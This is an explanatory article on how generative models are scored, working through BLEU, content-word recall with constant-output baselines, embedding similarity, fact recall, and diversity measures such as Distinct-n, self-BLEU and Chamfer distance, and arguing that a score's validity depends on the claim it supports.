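# Content recall, lexical diversity and distributional distance as measures of generative models, and why no single score settles validity

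## What is being judged when a generative model gets a score

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as sentences, photographs or speech. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, uses the term for any model that treats its training set as a sample from an unknown probability distribution and learns an estimate of that distribution. The distribution describes how likely each possible output is. A perfect model of English news reports would produce each kind of report about as often as real newspapers do.

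Much of the work on evaluation concerns large language models and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A large language model is a neural network that, after training on a very large body of text, estimates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is given the words so far. It writes by repeatedly drawing a next word according to those probabilities and adding it to the text, so the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which consists of a generator that turns random numbers into, say, an image, and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The two networks train against each other, and the generator improves by producing images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

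People who build generative models have to tell which are better, often many times a week. Paying human judges each time is slow and expensive, so they compute scores instead. Three common kinds of score measure how many of the right content words an output contains, how varied the outputs are, and how close the collection of outputs is to a collection of real examples. These scores can rank the same systems in opposite orders because they measure different things.

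### Tasks with many right answers

A multiple-choice test can be marked by matching each answer to a key, but translation has no such key. Papineni (2002) explains in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that a sentence has many correct translations, which differ in their choice and order of words.

Scoring a model against a single correct answer can favour an output that matches none of the acceptable answers. Goodfellow describes an experiment by Lotter and colleagues in which a model had to predict the next frame of a video of a moving head. The head could move in slightly different ways, so several next frames were acceptable. One model was trained to minimise the mean squared difference from the frame that actually came next, and the prediction with the lowest expected error was something like an average of the possible frames. The model therefore produced an image unlike any real frame,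 in which the ears almost vanished and the eyes blurred.

When there is no answer key, evaluators usually compare the generated output with a reference, which is a real example, usually made by a human. Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, note that a limited number of references cannot cover all the possible outputs of an open-ended task. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2023), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, add that comparison with references becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task is. For example, a reference is more useful for judging a translated sentence than a story, because the reference is only one of many possible stories.

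It also matters whether the model had an input to respond to. In conditional generation, each output must fit a particular input, such as a question, a picture or a brain recording. Gehrmann and colleagues write this as p(y|x), the probability of a text y given an input x. Unconditional generation has no x. A GAN that draws faces from random numbers isn't meant to produce any particular face, so an evaluator has no reference for each output and can only compare the generated faces as a group with real faces as a group.

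A score can be computed in two ways. An item-level score compares each output with its own reference, then averages the results. A set-level score compares all the outputs with all the references, ignoring which input each output belongs to. Suppose a thousand photographs each have a human caption, and a broken captioning system returns those same captions, each attached to the wrong photograph. The item-level score will be very low, but the set-level score will be perfect whatever the formula, because the outputs and references are identical as collections. Lan and colleagues call set-level scoring "corpus-level" and describe it as considerably coarser than scoring outputs one at a time. That is fair, though it is often the only way to compare a free generator with real data.

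Scores also differ in what they compare. Some count words or n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "the American plane" is a 3-gram that contains two 2-grams. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network uses to represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together. "Will not attend" and "would boycott" have no overlap in a word count, but a good embedding should place them near each other.

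### BLEU, worked through once

The best-known n-gram score is BLEU, which IBM researchers developed for machine translation. It is based on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) set out the calculation in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*.

BLEU begins with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the references. Plain precision is easy to inflate, since the output "the the the the" has perfect single-word precision if any reference contains "the". BLEU therefore clips the count, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent. It clips 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams the same way. For each n-gram length, BLEU divides the clipped matches over the whole test set by the number of n-grams of that length in the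 outputs, which gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. It combines them by their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, so the score is zero if any of them is zero.

Precision alone favours short outputs, because a system can score well by producing only the few words most likely to match a reference. BLEU corrects for this by multiplying its precision score by a brevity penalty. The normal remedy would be recall, the share of the reference that the output reproduces. Recall is unsuitable here because several references may use different words for the same thing, and a translation that reproduced all of them would be bad. The brevity penalty depends on c, the total length of the outputs, and r, the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each output. The penalty is 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. When c is half of r, the score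 is multiplied by e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example with four reference translations. The machine's sentence begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida." It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks. "When" and "taken" occur in none of the references. The sentence has two commas and no reference has more than one, so clipping removes the second. That leaves 15 matches out of 18 for single words. The matches are 10 out of 17 for bigrams, 5 out of 16 for trigrams and 3 out of 15 for 4-grams. The four precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, and their geometric mean is about 0.42. One of the references is also 18 words long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the BLEU score equals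 that mean.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring words don't match as a pair, and shuffle the pieces. The result starts "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm" and also scores 0.42. At least 40,320 orderings of the sentence score as well as the original.

BLEU pools counts across outputs before dividing, so it isn't strictly an average of separate scores. But it compares each output only with that output's own references, and for most purposes it behaves as an item-level score.

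### Three questions a user may ask

Someone who relies on a translation, or on a device that turns brain recordings into sentences, mostly wants to know whether a particular output conveys what it should. Scores that measure this judge each output separately and need a reference for every input. The simplest is content recall, the share of a reference's content words (the words left after removing function words such as "the") that appear in the output. BLEU also counts matches with the reference but divides by the length of the output instead of the length of the reference, so padding an output with extra words usually lowers its BLEU score but can never lower its content recall.

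A teacher who asks a model for two hundred practice problems needs them to differ from one another, and diversity scores measure this. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU computes BLEU for each output using the other outputs as references, so a high value means low diversity. In their basic form, these scores use no inputs or separate reference texts, so they are easy to compute but don't measure whether any of the problems makes sense.

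A score can also measure how closely the collection resembles real data by comparing embeddings of the two. This matters to anyone who wants to use generated faces in place of photographs, or to know whether a model has learned the intended distribution. The most familiar such score, the Fréchet distance, compares only the means and covariances of the embeddings. Lan and colleagues list a version for text, along with MAUVE, which measures how far the distributions of human and machine text diverge. These scores need real examples, but the examples don't have to be matched to individual outputs.

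The last two questions are easy to confuse, but mode collapse shows why both seem necessary. Mode collapse occurs when a generator concentrates on one or a few kinds of output although the real data have many. (A mode is a peak in the distribution, roughly one kind of thing the data contain.) In a GAN, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, the generator learns to map several different random inputs to the same output. Each output may be flawless, so inspecting a single one won't reveal the fault. A diversity score can detect the repetition without any real data, but judging how much variety there should be requires a comparison with real data. A collection of passport photographs, for example, should be less varied than a collection of holiday photographs.

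Papineni and colleagues, who developed BLEU, warned that a single-number metric cannot be expected to track both the adequacy of a translation (whether the meaning came through) and its fluency (whether the text reads well) unless the two are highly correlated. In their French and Spanish data, matching short n-grams predicted adequacy better, and matching long ones predicted fluency better. Adequacy and fluency are not always correlated. In a reanalysis of summaries by Graham, reported by Gehrmann and colleagues, human raters' marks for language quality were almost uncorrelated with their marks for how much of the source's meaning the summaries conveyed. Both are aspects of the first question, and a single score would also have to cover variety and resemblance to real data.

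### Valid for which claim?

It is tempting at this point to ask which of the scores is valid. The question is badly formed. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a score is used to make, so a score can be valid for one claim and worthless for another. This is the established view in educational testing, where, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, validity is a property of the interpretation and use of a test's scores and not of the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the same idea to machine-learning benchmarks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, spells out a consequence: one benchmark result may give good grounds for expecting success on further items of the same type, and hardly any for expecting success in open-ended professional work. (Some writers use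 the word differently. For Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, validity is a quality of the generated data themselves, alongside fidelity and diversity.)

BLEU is a good example because many people have checked it against human judgment. Reiter, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Most of the correlations for whole machine translation systems were 0.70 or higher, which the review counts as at least medium. Correlations were poor for individual texts and for systems that generate language in tasks other than translation. So a rise in BLEU after a team changes its translation system is some evidence that the change helped, but a high score for a particular sentence is much weaker evidence that the sentence is a good translation.

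Two translations in Callison-Burch and colleagues show how the second claim fails. Both concern an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference, and they match the references about equally well. The first matches 27 single words and ten 4-grams, and the second matches 24 and 12. Two judges gave the first, which leaves out the boycott, 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. They gave the second 5 and 4. It has "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott", and BLEU gives no credit for that paraphrase.

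Even the claim about whole systems holds only within limits. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine translations of phrases and edited the result. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy scores across the seven entries, but 87% when that entry was excluded. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest that BLEU may be valid only for comparing sufficiently similar systems. Reiter found that BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied even for the same language pair at the same annual competition. For English–German news translation, it was −0.43 in 2009 and 0.83 in 2013. There is also little evidence that people would get more done with the higher-scoring system. Only one of the 34 papers had compared BLEU scores of whole systems with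 performance on a task, and every correlation it reported was low or negative.

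## Recall of content words

In BLEU's single-word count, a matched "the" has the same weight as a matched "boycott". Function words make up much of ordinary text, so an output can have many matches while conveying almost nothing. Content recall avoids this by ignoring function words. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this name and counts only nouns, verbs and adjectives, but the idea is much older.

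### How to compute it

An evaluator first tokenises the reference and the output, which means splitting them into words, usually in lower case and without punctuation. The next step is to delete the function words, normally with a ready-made list of "stop words". Some evaluators then reduce the remaining words to their stems, so that "walked" and "walking" both become "walk". If C(r) is the set of content words left in the reference and C(y) the set left in the output, then

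content recall = |C(r) ∩ C(y)| / |C(r)|

where the bars mean "the number of words in". A system's score is the average over all its outputs.

Suppose the reference is "The nurse gave the frightened child a warm blanket" and the output is "A nurse is giving the child some blankets". The reference has six content words, and exact matching finds two of them, "nurse" and "child", for a recall of 0.33. Stemming turns "blankets" into "blanket" and raises the score to 0.50. It doesn't match "gave" with "giving", because a stemmer only strips endings. A lemmatiser, which looks up dictionary forms, turns both into "give" and raises the score to 0.67. The score has doubled for the same output, so content recall figures from two papers are comparable only if both prepared the words in the same way.

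On the same pair, four of the output's eight words occur in the reference, so BLEU's single-word precision is 4 out of 8, but two of the matches are "a" and "the". ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, divides by the length of the reference instead. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defines ROUGE-N as the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains, so ROUGE-1 here is 4 out of 9.

ROUGE-1 without stop words is nearly the same as content recall, so Lin's tests are evidence about both. Lin compared ROUGE with human scores for how much of a reference summary's content each system had covered. For 100-word summaries of several documents, removing stop words raised the correlation across 14 systems from 0.48 to 0.86. For ten-word summaries, it lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.49, though across only six systems. Lin concludes that removing stop words usually helps. In all these tasks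 the organisers set the approximate length of the summaries, so systems could do little to raise their recall by padding.

A metric can favour content words without excluding function words. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes a version of METEOR, a translation metric that matches synonyms as well as identical words, in which evaluators can give function words less weight.

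Constrained generation has a score that resembles content recall. If a user asks for a sentence containing "dog", "throw" and "catch", the evaluator checks what share of the three words appears. But the system received those words as input, so full coverage shows only that it followed the instruction. In content recall, the system is not given the reference and must work out the words from a question, a document or a recording.

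### Five hard cases

The table below lists five outputs that might cause problems for content-word recall, with one of Lin's examples, "Police killed the gunman", as the reference. Precision here is the share of the output's content words that occur in the reference.

| Case | Output | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Officers shot the attacker dead | 0/3 | 0/4 |
| Negation | Police have not killed the gunman | 3/3 | 3/3 |
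| Swapped roles | The gunman killed police | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| List of guesses | police, soldier, driver, gunman, hostage, thief, killed, arrested, wounded, chased, freed, missed | 3/3 | 3/12 |
| False padding | Police killed the gunman, who had taken nine hostages at a Boston bank | 3/3 | 3/8 |

The paraphrase is the only output that gives the reference's meaning and nothing false, and it is the only one that scores zero.

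Precision does not help with the first three rows. The negated sentence has perfect precision because "not" is on many stop-word lists. Counting "not" as a content word lowers the sentence's precision to 3/4, the same penalty as for one harmless extra adjective.

Comparing word order helps a little to detect swapped roles. Lin's ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Against the reference above, "police kill the gunman" has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" has 0.5. But English can express the same roles in more than one order, so a correct sentence can also score low. "The gunman was killed by police" has a recall of 0.5 because the longest sequence it shares with the reference is "the gunman".

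Recall scores for longer answers can also miss errors in how items are paired. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, includes a score that counts how many reference items appear anywhere in the output. One of its examples pairs four song titles with four years. The scorer counts titles and years separately, so an answer with two of the four pairs gets 4 out of 8. An answer with all eight items would get full marks even if it paired every song with the wrong year.

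Precision is low when an output lists many wrong guesses, so evaluators often combine it with recall in an F1 score, equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). *Vision Guided Generative Pre-trained Language Models for Multimodal Abstractive Summarization* (2021) uses a Content F1 of this kind, calculated after removing function words and words too common in the task to be informative.

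The padded sentence would have the same precision, 3/8, even if there really had been nine hostages at a Boston bank. Precision against a reference measures how much the output adds, regardless of whether the additions are true.

This makes F1 a poor score for systems that answer in full sentences. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the expected answer is "Sweden". The reply "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00, but "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40, because this version of F1 counts all four words and precision is therefore 1/4. With the same model, changing only the instructions on how to answer raised average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) reports that 61% of the errors it analysed were answers that were simply more elaborate than the reference.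 It also reports that recall correlated better with human judgment than precision did (0.60 against 0.44).

Whether to measure precision as well as recall depends on how long a good output should be. A translation or a decoded sentence should be about as long as its reference, so extra words are a fault. Extra words may be welcome in a chatbot's answer, but an evaluator has to check them against something other than the reference.

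### What a constant output scores

Whether a content recall of 8% is low depends on what a system could score without using its input. One way to find out is to score a control baseline, a deliberately uninformative system. The simplest such system gives the same output every time.

Let B be the set of content words in that fixed output. Each word of B that occurs in reference rᵢ adds 1/|C(rᵢ)| to the recall for item i. Averaging over N items and grouping the terms by word gives

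average recall = Σ v(w) over the words w in B

v(w) = (1/N) × Σ 1/|C(rᵢ)| over the references that contain w

Each word w therefore has a value v(w) that does not depend on the other words in B, and the best constant output with k content words uses the k words with the highest values. If every reference has L content words, v(w) is the share of references that contain w, divided by L, so the best words are the ones that occur in the most references. When lengths differ, a match in a short reference is worth more, which can change the order somewhat.

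In a hypothetical test set of film reviews with ten content words each, "film" occurs in 30% of the reviews, "story" in 20%, "good" in 15%, "character" in 10% and "makes" in 5%. A system that answers every input with "The film makes a good story of its character" recalls an average of 0.8 of the ten content words per review, so its content recall is 8%. A fixed answer used as a baseline needs a length limit, because a system that printed the whole dictionary would have a content recall of 100%.

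A system that ignores its input and draws a sentence at random each time can't have higher expected recall than the best constant output of the same length, because its expected recall is an average of the scores those sentences would get as constant outputs. If a system beats the best constant output of the same length by more than sampling error, its outputs must depend on its inputs.

A system might use its input to occasionally get a rare, informative word right and still score below a list of common words. In Wang and colleagues' test on brain recordings, a system that produced the same sentence for every input scored 2.04%, while a system whose sentences varied scored 1.24%. They attribute the higher score to frequent words that the first system had memorised.

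Removing stop words lowers the baseline but can't eliminate it, since some content words will always be more common than others. Raw recall is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the baseline, preferably one that uses words chosen from the training data and matches the system's output length.

### Matching meaning instead of words

The usual solution to the paraphrase problem is a metric that compares embeddings. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, find that such metrics generally work better than word matching when wording varies. But they are slower, and their results change with the encoder (the network that produces the embeddings). They can also give high similarity scores to sentences with opposite meanings, so the negated sentence in the table might still score well.

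*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, February 2026) shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. The study tested four open language models on questions people had asked on Reddit in September 2025. The reference for each question was a language model's summary of the human replies. Over 11,515 questions, the models' average BLEU-1 (BLEU with single words only) ranged from 0.57% to 7.58%. Their average cosine similarity, which is 100% when two embeddings point in the same direction, ranged from 99.10% to 99.51%. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the meaning of the references while using almost entirely different words.

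Their own examples make this hard to accept. For a question about relationship advice, the reference mentioned open and honest communication, and a model advised people to communicate openly and honestly. This real paraphrase scored 99.53%. For a question about the strangest unsolved mystery, the reference listed the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and several others. A model named Amelia Earhart, who wasn't on the list, and scored 99.52%. A bare list of office words, starting with "Hello, thanks, please", scored 97.95% against a summary that described the replies in general terms.

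Scores this high can arise without any shared meaning. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a component of length 10 common to all texts and a component of length 1 specific to the text. If the specific components of two texts are at right angles to each other and to the common component, the texts have nothing particular in common, but their cosine similarity is 100/101, or 99.0%. Researchers can check for this with another control baseline, in which each answer is scored against the reference for a different question. If these shuffled pairs also get about 99%, the headline figure is almost no evidence of shared meaning.

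A score with a narrow range can still rank systems, and with more than eleven thousand questions, even small differences between the models were statistically significant. But the rankings differ slightly between scores. GPT-OSS-20B ranks last by cosine similarity, while Gemma2-9B ranks last by BERTScore and MoverScore, two other embedding-based scores in the study. A separate classifier judged that 86% to 90% of the answers neither followed from the reference nor contradicted it, which is more consistent with answers that share the reference's topic than with answers that share its meaning.

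The low BLEU scores don't prove that the answers are bad either. Amelia Earhart is a good reply to the question about mysteries. The low word overlap correctly shows that the reply doesn't reproduce the reference, but a good answer to an open question doesn't have to match it.

### Recall of facts

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 measures recall of facts instead of words. An evaluator breaks the reference, or a set of source documents, into short statements, and a person or a language model judges which of them the output conveys. Fact recall is the fraction of statements conveyed. If the judge is competent, this handles the first three rows of the table, because "The gunman killed police" doesn't convey that police killed the gunman.

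*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) compared the two approaches by how accurately each identified the reference facts an answer covered. Where the facts were mostly named entities, such as people and places, searching for the exact name scored an F1 of 0.78. On experts' free-form prose, a looser form of text matching scored 0.01. The paper's own method first shortlists statements with similar words or embeddings, then asks a language model whether any of them implies the reference fact. Its best versions scored 0.91 on the named entities and 0.55 on the expert prose.

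In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) applied fact recall to systems that search documents and write an answer. A language model listed the facts a good answer should contain, marked some as vital, and checked each answer for them. This ranked the systems in nearly the same order as human assessors who edited the facts and checked the answers themselves. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was 0.887. When assessors wrote the facts from scratch, it was 0.727. Within single questions the average τ was only 0.36 to 0.54, so the automatic score is much better for comparing systems than for diagnosing one answer. Assessors needed about an hour per question to edit the facts and two and a half hours to write them.

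Evidence from a similar kind of scoring suggests that fact recall may not merely favour long answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), language models marked answers against a list of criteria. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But answers from one group of writers averaged about 520 characters and scored no better overall than answers of about 230 characters (0.868 against 0.875). The judges apparently gave credit for the criteria an answer met and none for length alone.

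False padding remains a problem because adding false statements to an answer doesn't lower its recall. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) therefore also reports fact precision, the share of an answer's claims that retrieved evidence supports. Unlike word precision, fact precision can credit a true claim that is missing from the reference. On one set of long-answer questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the most claims, about eight for every reference fact. It had the highest recall of six models, 44.4%, and the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per reference fact and had the highest precision, 38.6%, but recall alone would rank it below Gemini because its recall was slightly lower, at 42.6%. The precision figures depend heavily on the search. On biographies, no model exceeded 15%, which probably reflects gaps in the retrieved evidence as well as mistakes.

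Jafari and colleagues also weight each fact by its importance, so that omitting a minor detail lowers recall less than omitting the main point. *FactCorrector* (2026) defines recall without a list of expected facts, as min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported statements in the answer and K is a target number. As written, the formula has no term for relevance, so a model that answered every question with the same K true statements about geography would have perfect recall, and perfect precision too, unless the evaluator first removed irrelevant statements.

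Systems can also game fact lists. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) gave a system the facts that the evaluators would look for, and its fact recall rose by 44% to 59%. A milder form of this can happen without a leak. When *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) compared automatically generated fact lists with human ones, ten systems built around their own fact lists got highly inflated automatic scores. The paper recommends keeping the evaluating model separate from the generating models.

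## Diversity within a set of outputs

Recall scores compare each output with its own reference, so they can't detect when a system gives nearly the same reply to everyone, a common fault in early neural chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, found that four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies from a model trained on film subtitles. They measured the problem by counting distinct words, and their score, Distinct-n, became the usual measure of diversity in chatbot replies.

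### Distinct-n

Distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Suppose a chatbot answers three people with "I don't know", "I don't know" and "I am going home". The replies contain ten words, six of them different, so Distinct-1 is 0.60. They contain seven word pairs, five of them different, so Distinct-2 is 0.71. Li and colleagues instead divided the number of different pairs by the number of words, which would give 0.50 here, so their Distinct-2 figures aren't comparable with those from the usual formula.

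In this example the count runs across prompts. Evaluators also compute Distinct-n within one text or across several samples for one prompt, and the results can be very different. If a model answers each of 100 prompts with the same sentence of ten different words, Distinct-1 is 1.0 within each text but 0.01 across the prompts. A model with a different fixed answer to every prompt looks varied across prompts, but ten samples for any one prompt are identical, so Distinct-1 across them is at most 0.10.

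The appropriate count depends on the use. A teacher who wants two hundred practice problems needs variety across samples for one prompt. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) measures this by joining ten samples for each input and counting n-grams in the combined text. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a score for a single text, equal to 1 minus Distinct-n, which is high when a model keeps repeating a phrase.

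### Why longer text scores lower

Distinct-1 is the same measure as the type–token ratio, and linguists knew its main fault long before chatbots existed: it falls as a text gets longer. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) cites research on children's speech, going back to 1944, that found this effect. Every extra word adds to the total, but only a new word adds to the number of different words, and new words become rarer as the text goes on.

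Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer, even if the generator works in the same way throughout. Suppose a generator picks each word at random from 1,000 equally common words. The chance that a particular word hasn't appeared after C picks is 0.999^C, so the expected number of different words is 1,000 × (1 − 0.999^C). That is about 95 in a text of 100 words, 632 in 1,000 words and practically all 1,000 in 10,000 words, so distinct-1 falls from 0.95 to 0.63 to 0.10. Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words to avoid favouring long replies, but the ratio favours short ones.

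Liu and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the number of different words one would expect in a text of that length:

expectation-adjusted Distinct = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C is the total number of words and V is the vocabulary size. The random generator scores about 1.0 at all three lengths.

The correction was tested on ten chatbot systems, with each score calculated over all of a system's replies to a test set. Two systems tied on ordinary Distinct-1 at 2.35%, but one wrote longer replies, averaging 9.9 words against 8.7. Its adjusted score was 5.23%, against 4.80% for the other, and human raters also found its replies slightly more varied. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. This is modest evidence because only ten systems were compared.

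The formula also assumes that every word is equally common, which is far from true of English. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that the expected count for real text grows roughly in proportion to the count for this idealised text. As texts got longer, the adjusted score stayed steady on film subtitles and Reddit posts but still fell on Twitter. The correction makes almost no difference for small sets. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that they used, ten replies of 30 words each are expected to contain 298.5 distinct words out of 300, so the adjusted score is within 1% of the ordinary one. Real replies start repeating common words such as "the" and "is" much sooner than the formula predicts.

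Comparing texts of equal length is therefore safer when there are only a handful of samples. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each text's diversity score only against the scores of texts of the same length, a method that works with any diversity score.

### Self-BLEU and the number of samples

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a software platform for testing text generators, turned BLEU into a measure of repetition. For N outputs, the formula is

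self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(yᵢ, the other N − 1 outputs)

The three outputs "the dog ran home", "the dog ran away" and "a cat slept soundly" have a self-BLEU of 0.47 if only single words and word pairs count. The first output shares three of its four words and two of its three pairs with the others, so its BLEU score is √(3/4 × 2/3), or 0.71. The second also scores 0.71 and the third scores 0, and self-BLEU is the average of the three scores.

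Adding a fourth output, "a cat ran home", raises the score of "the dog ran home" to 1, because every word and pair in it now occurs somewhere in the other outputs, although no other output is the same sentence. Self-BLEU for the four outputs is 0.73. The set now looks much more repetitive, mainly because each output has more references to match.

*On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the analysis of BLEU by considering one-word texts. In a set of N outputs, each output then counts as a repetition if any of the other N − 1 is the same word. For the generator with 1,000 equally common words, the expected self-BLEU is 1 − 0.999^(N−1), which is about 0.9% for ten outputs, 63% for a thousand and practically 100% for ten thousand.

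Sample sizes for self-BLEU differ widely between papers. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) computes it among a group of responses to a single prompt. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared each of 1,000 texts with 4,999 others, and *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) used 10,000 samples. The two larger sets also span multiple prompts, so the three papers' scores should not be compared with one another.

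Self-BLEU also depends on the maximum n-gram length. In Zhu and colleagues' results, one language model scored 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with n-grams of up to five. Some papers report 1 minus self-BLEU, so that a higher number means more variety. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) found a fault in the official code, which kept the first batch of outputs as references in every later evaluation and so compared new outputs with old ones.

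### How sentences begin

Models that fall back on templates often show it in the first few words. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of sentence openings, taking the first two words of each output:

H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b)

where p(b) is the share of outputs that begin with the word pair b. If four of eight outputs begin with "He was", two with "The movie", one with "She wrote" and one with "In 1920", the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Raising 2 to this power gives 3.4, the number of equally common openings that would have the same entropy.

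Wang and colleagues compute the entropy of sentence openings across prompts, with one output for each brain recording. The human sentences in their test scored 6.35 bits, equivalent to about 82 equally common openings. An earlier decoder, which often began with "He was", scored 2.18 bits, equivalent to between four and five.

The entropy of N outputs can't exceed log₂ N, so it also depends on the number of outputs. Words after the second don't affect it, so a system could raise it by varying the openings, even if it finished every sentence the same way.

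### Different words or different ideas

"I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" have almost no words in common, so a chatbot that alternates between them scores better on all of these measures than one that sticks to either. In their chatbot study, Li and colleagues tried a technique that produced this kind of variety, and it did not improve performance. They also compared their system with an older one that had nearly twice its Distinct-1 (0.098 against 0.051), but human judges, told to prefer replies specific to the conversation, favoured the newer system. Distinct-1 can also miss a difference in meaning. "Police killed the gunman" and "The gunman killed police" together score the same as two copies of either sentence.

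In 2021, Tevet and Berant tested diversity metrics against human judgment, distinguishing variety of form from variety of content. They made sets of outputs more or less varied by adjusting settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) reports that their crowdworkers often disagreed, and that people's judgments of variety tended to get mixed up with judgments of quality.

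Zhang and colleagues built sets of sentences whose differences they knew in advance. For each of 1,497 groups of words, such as "dog", "throw", "frisbee" and "catch", a language model wrote four everyday sentences containing those words, called the default set. The researchers then replaced some sentences with paraphrases, and separately made nonsensical and scrambled versions. The table shows average scores across prompts for sets of four sentences, with GPT-4-turbo as the writer. Self-BLEU-3, which uses n-grams of up to three words, is reversed so that higher numbers mean more variety in both columns. The Chamfer score is the average distance from each sentence's embedding to its nearest neighbour in the set.

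| Set of four sentences | Reversed self-BLEU-3 | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| Three originals and a paraphrase of one | 73.4 | 12.4 |
| Two originals and a paraphrase of each | 64.2 | 3.1 |
| Two originals and two paraphrases of one | 63.3 | 9.5 |
| Nonsensical sentences | 81.0 | 35.2 |
| Default with nouns and pronouns shuffled | 89.1 | 22.5 |
| Default with all words shuffled | 96.8 | 21.3 |

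Average self-BLEU-3 and Chamfer scores both fall when paraphrases replace original sentences, but Chamfer scores distinguish individual sets better. Zhang and colleagues sampled 200 sets and compared the default version with a version made of two originals and their paraphrases. The self-BLEU-3 scores of the two versions overlapped heavily, while the Chamfer scores were much better separated. Self-BLEU-3 can therefore reflect the loss of variety on average and still be unreliable for many individual sets.

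However, this comparison makes the Chamfer score look better than it is. When every sentence has a paraphrase in the set, every nearest neighbour is very close, and the score drops almost to zero. The set with two paraphrases of one sentence also contains only two ideas, but its Chamfer score is three times as high because one sentence has no paraphrase. Similarly, a hundred sentences that express fifty ideas twice each would score about as low as a hundred copies of one sentence.

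The bottom rows show why random text looks diverse. Shuffled words rarely form the same three-word sequence twice, so the scrambled sentences have almost no overlap under self-BLEU-3 and score as the most varied of all. Shuffling hardly changes the Chamfer score, which is highest for the nonsensical sentences. In one nonsensical set, dogs gather at midnight to catch the moon and a frisbee stores sunlight. The embeddings of sentences like these are probably far apart because the sentences are so unrelated.

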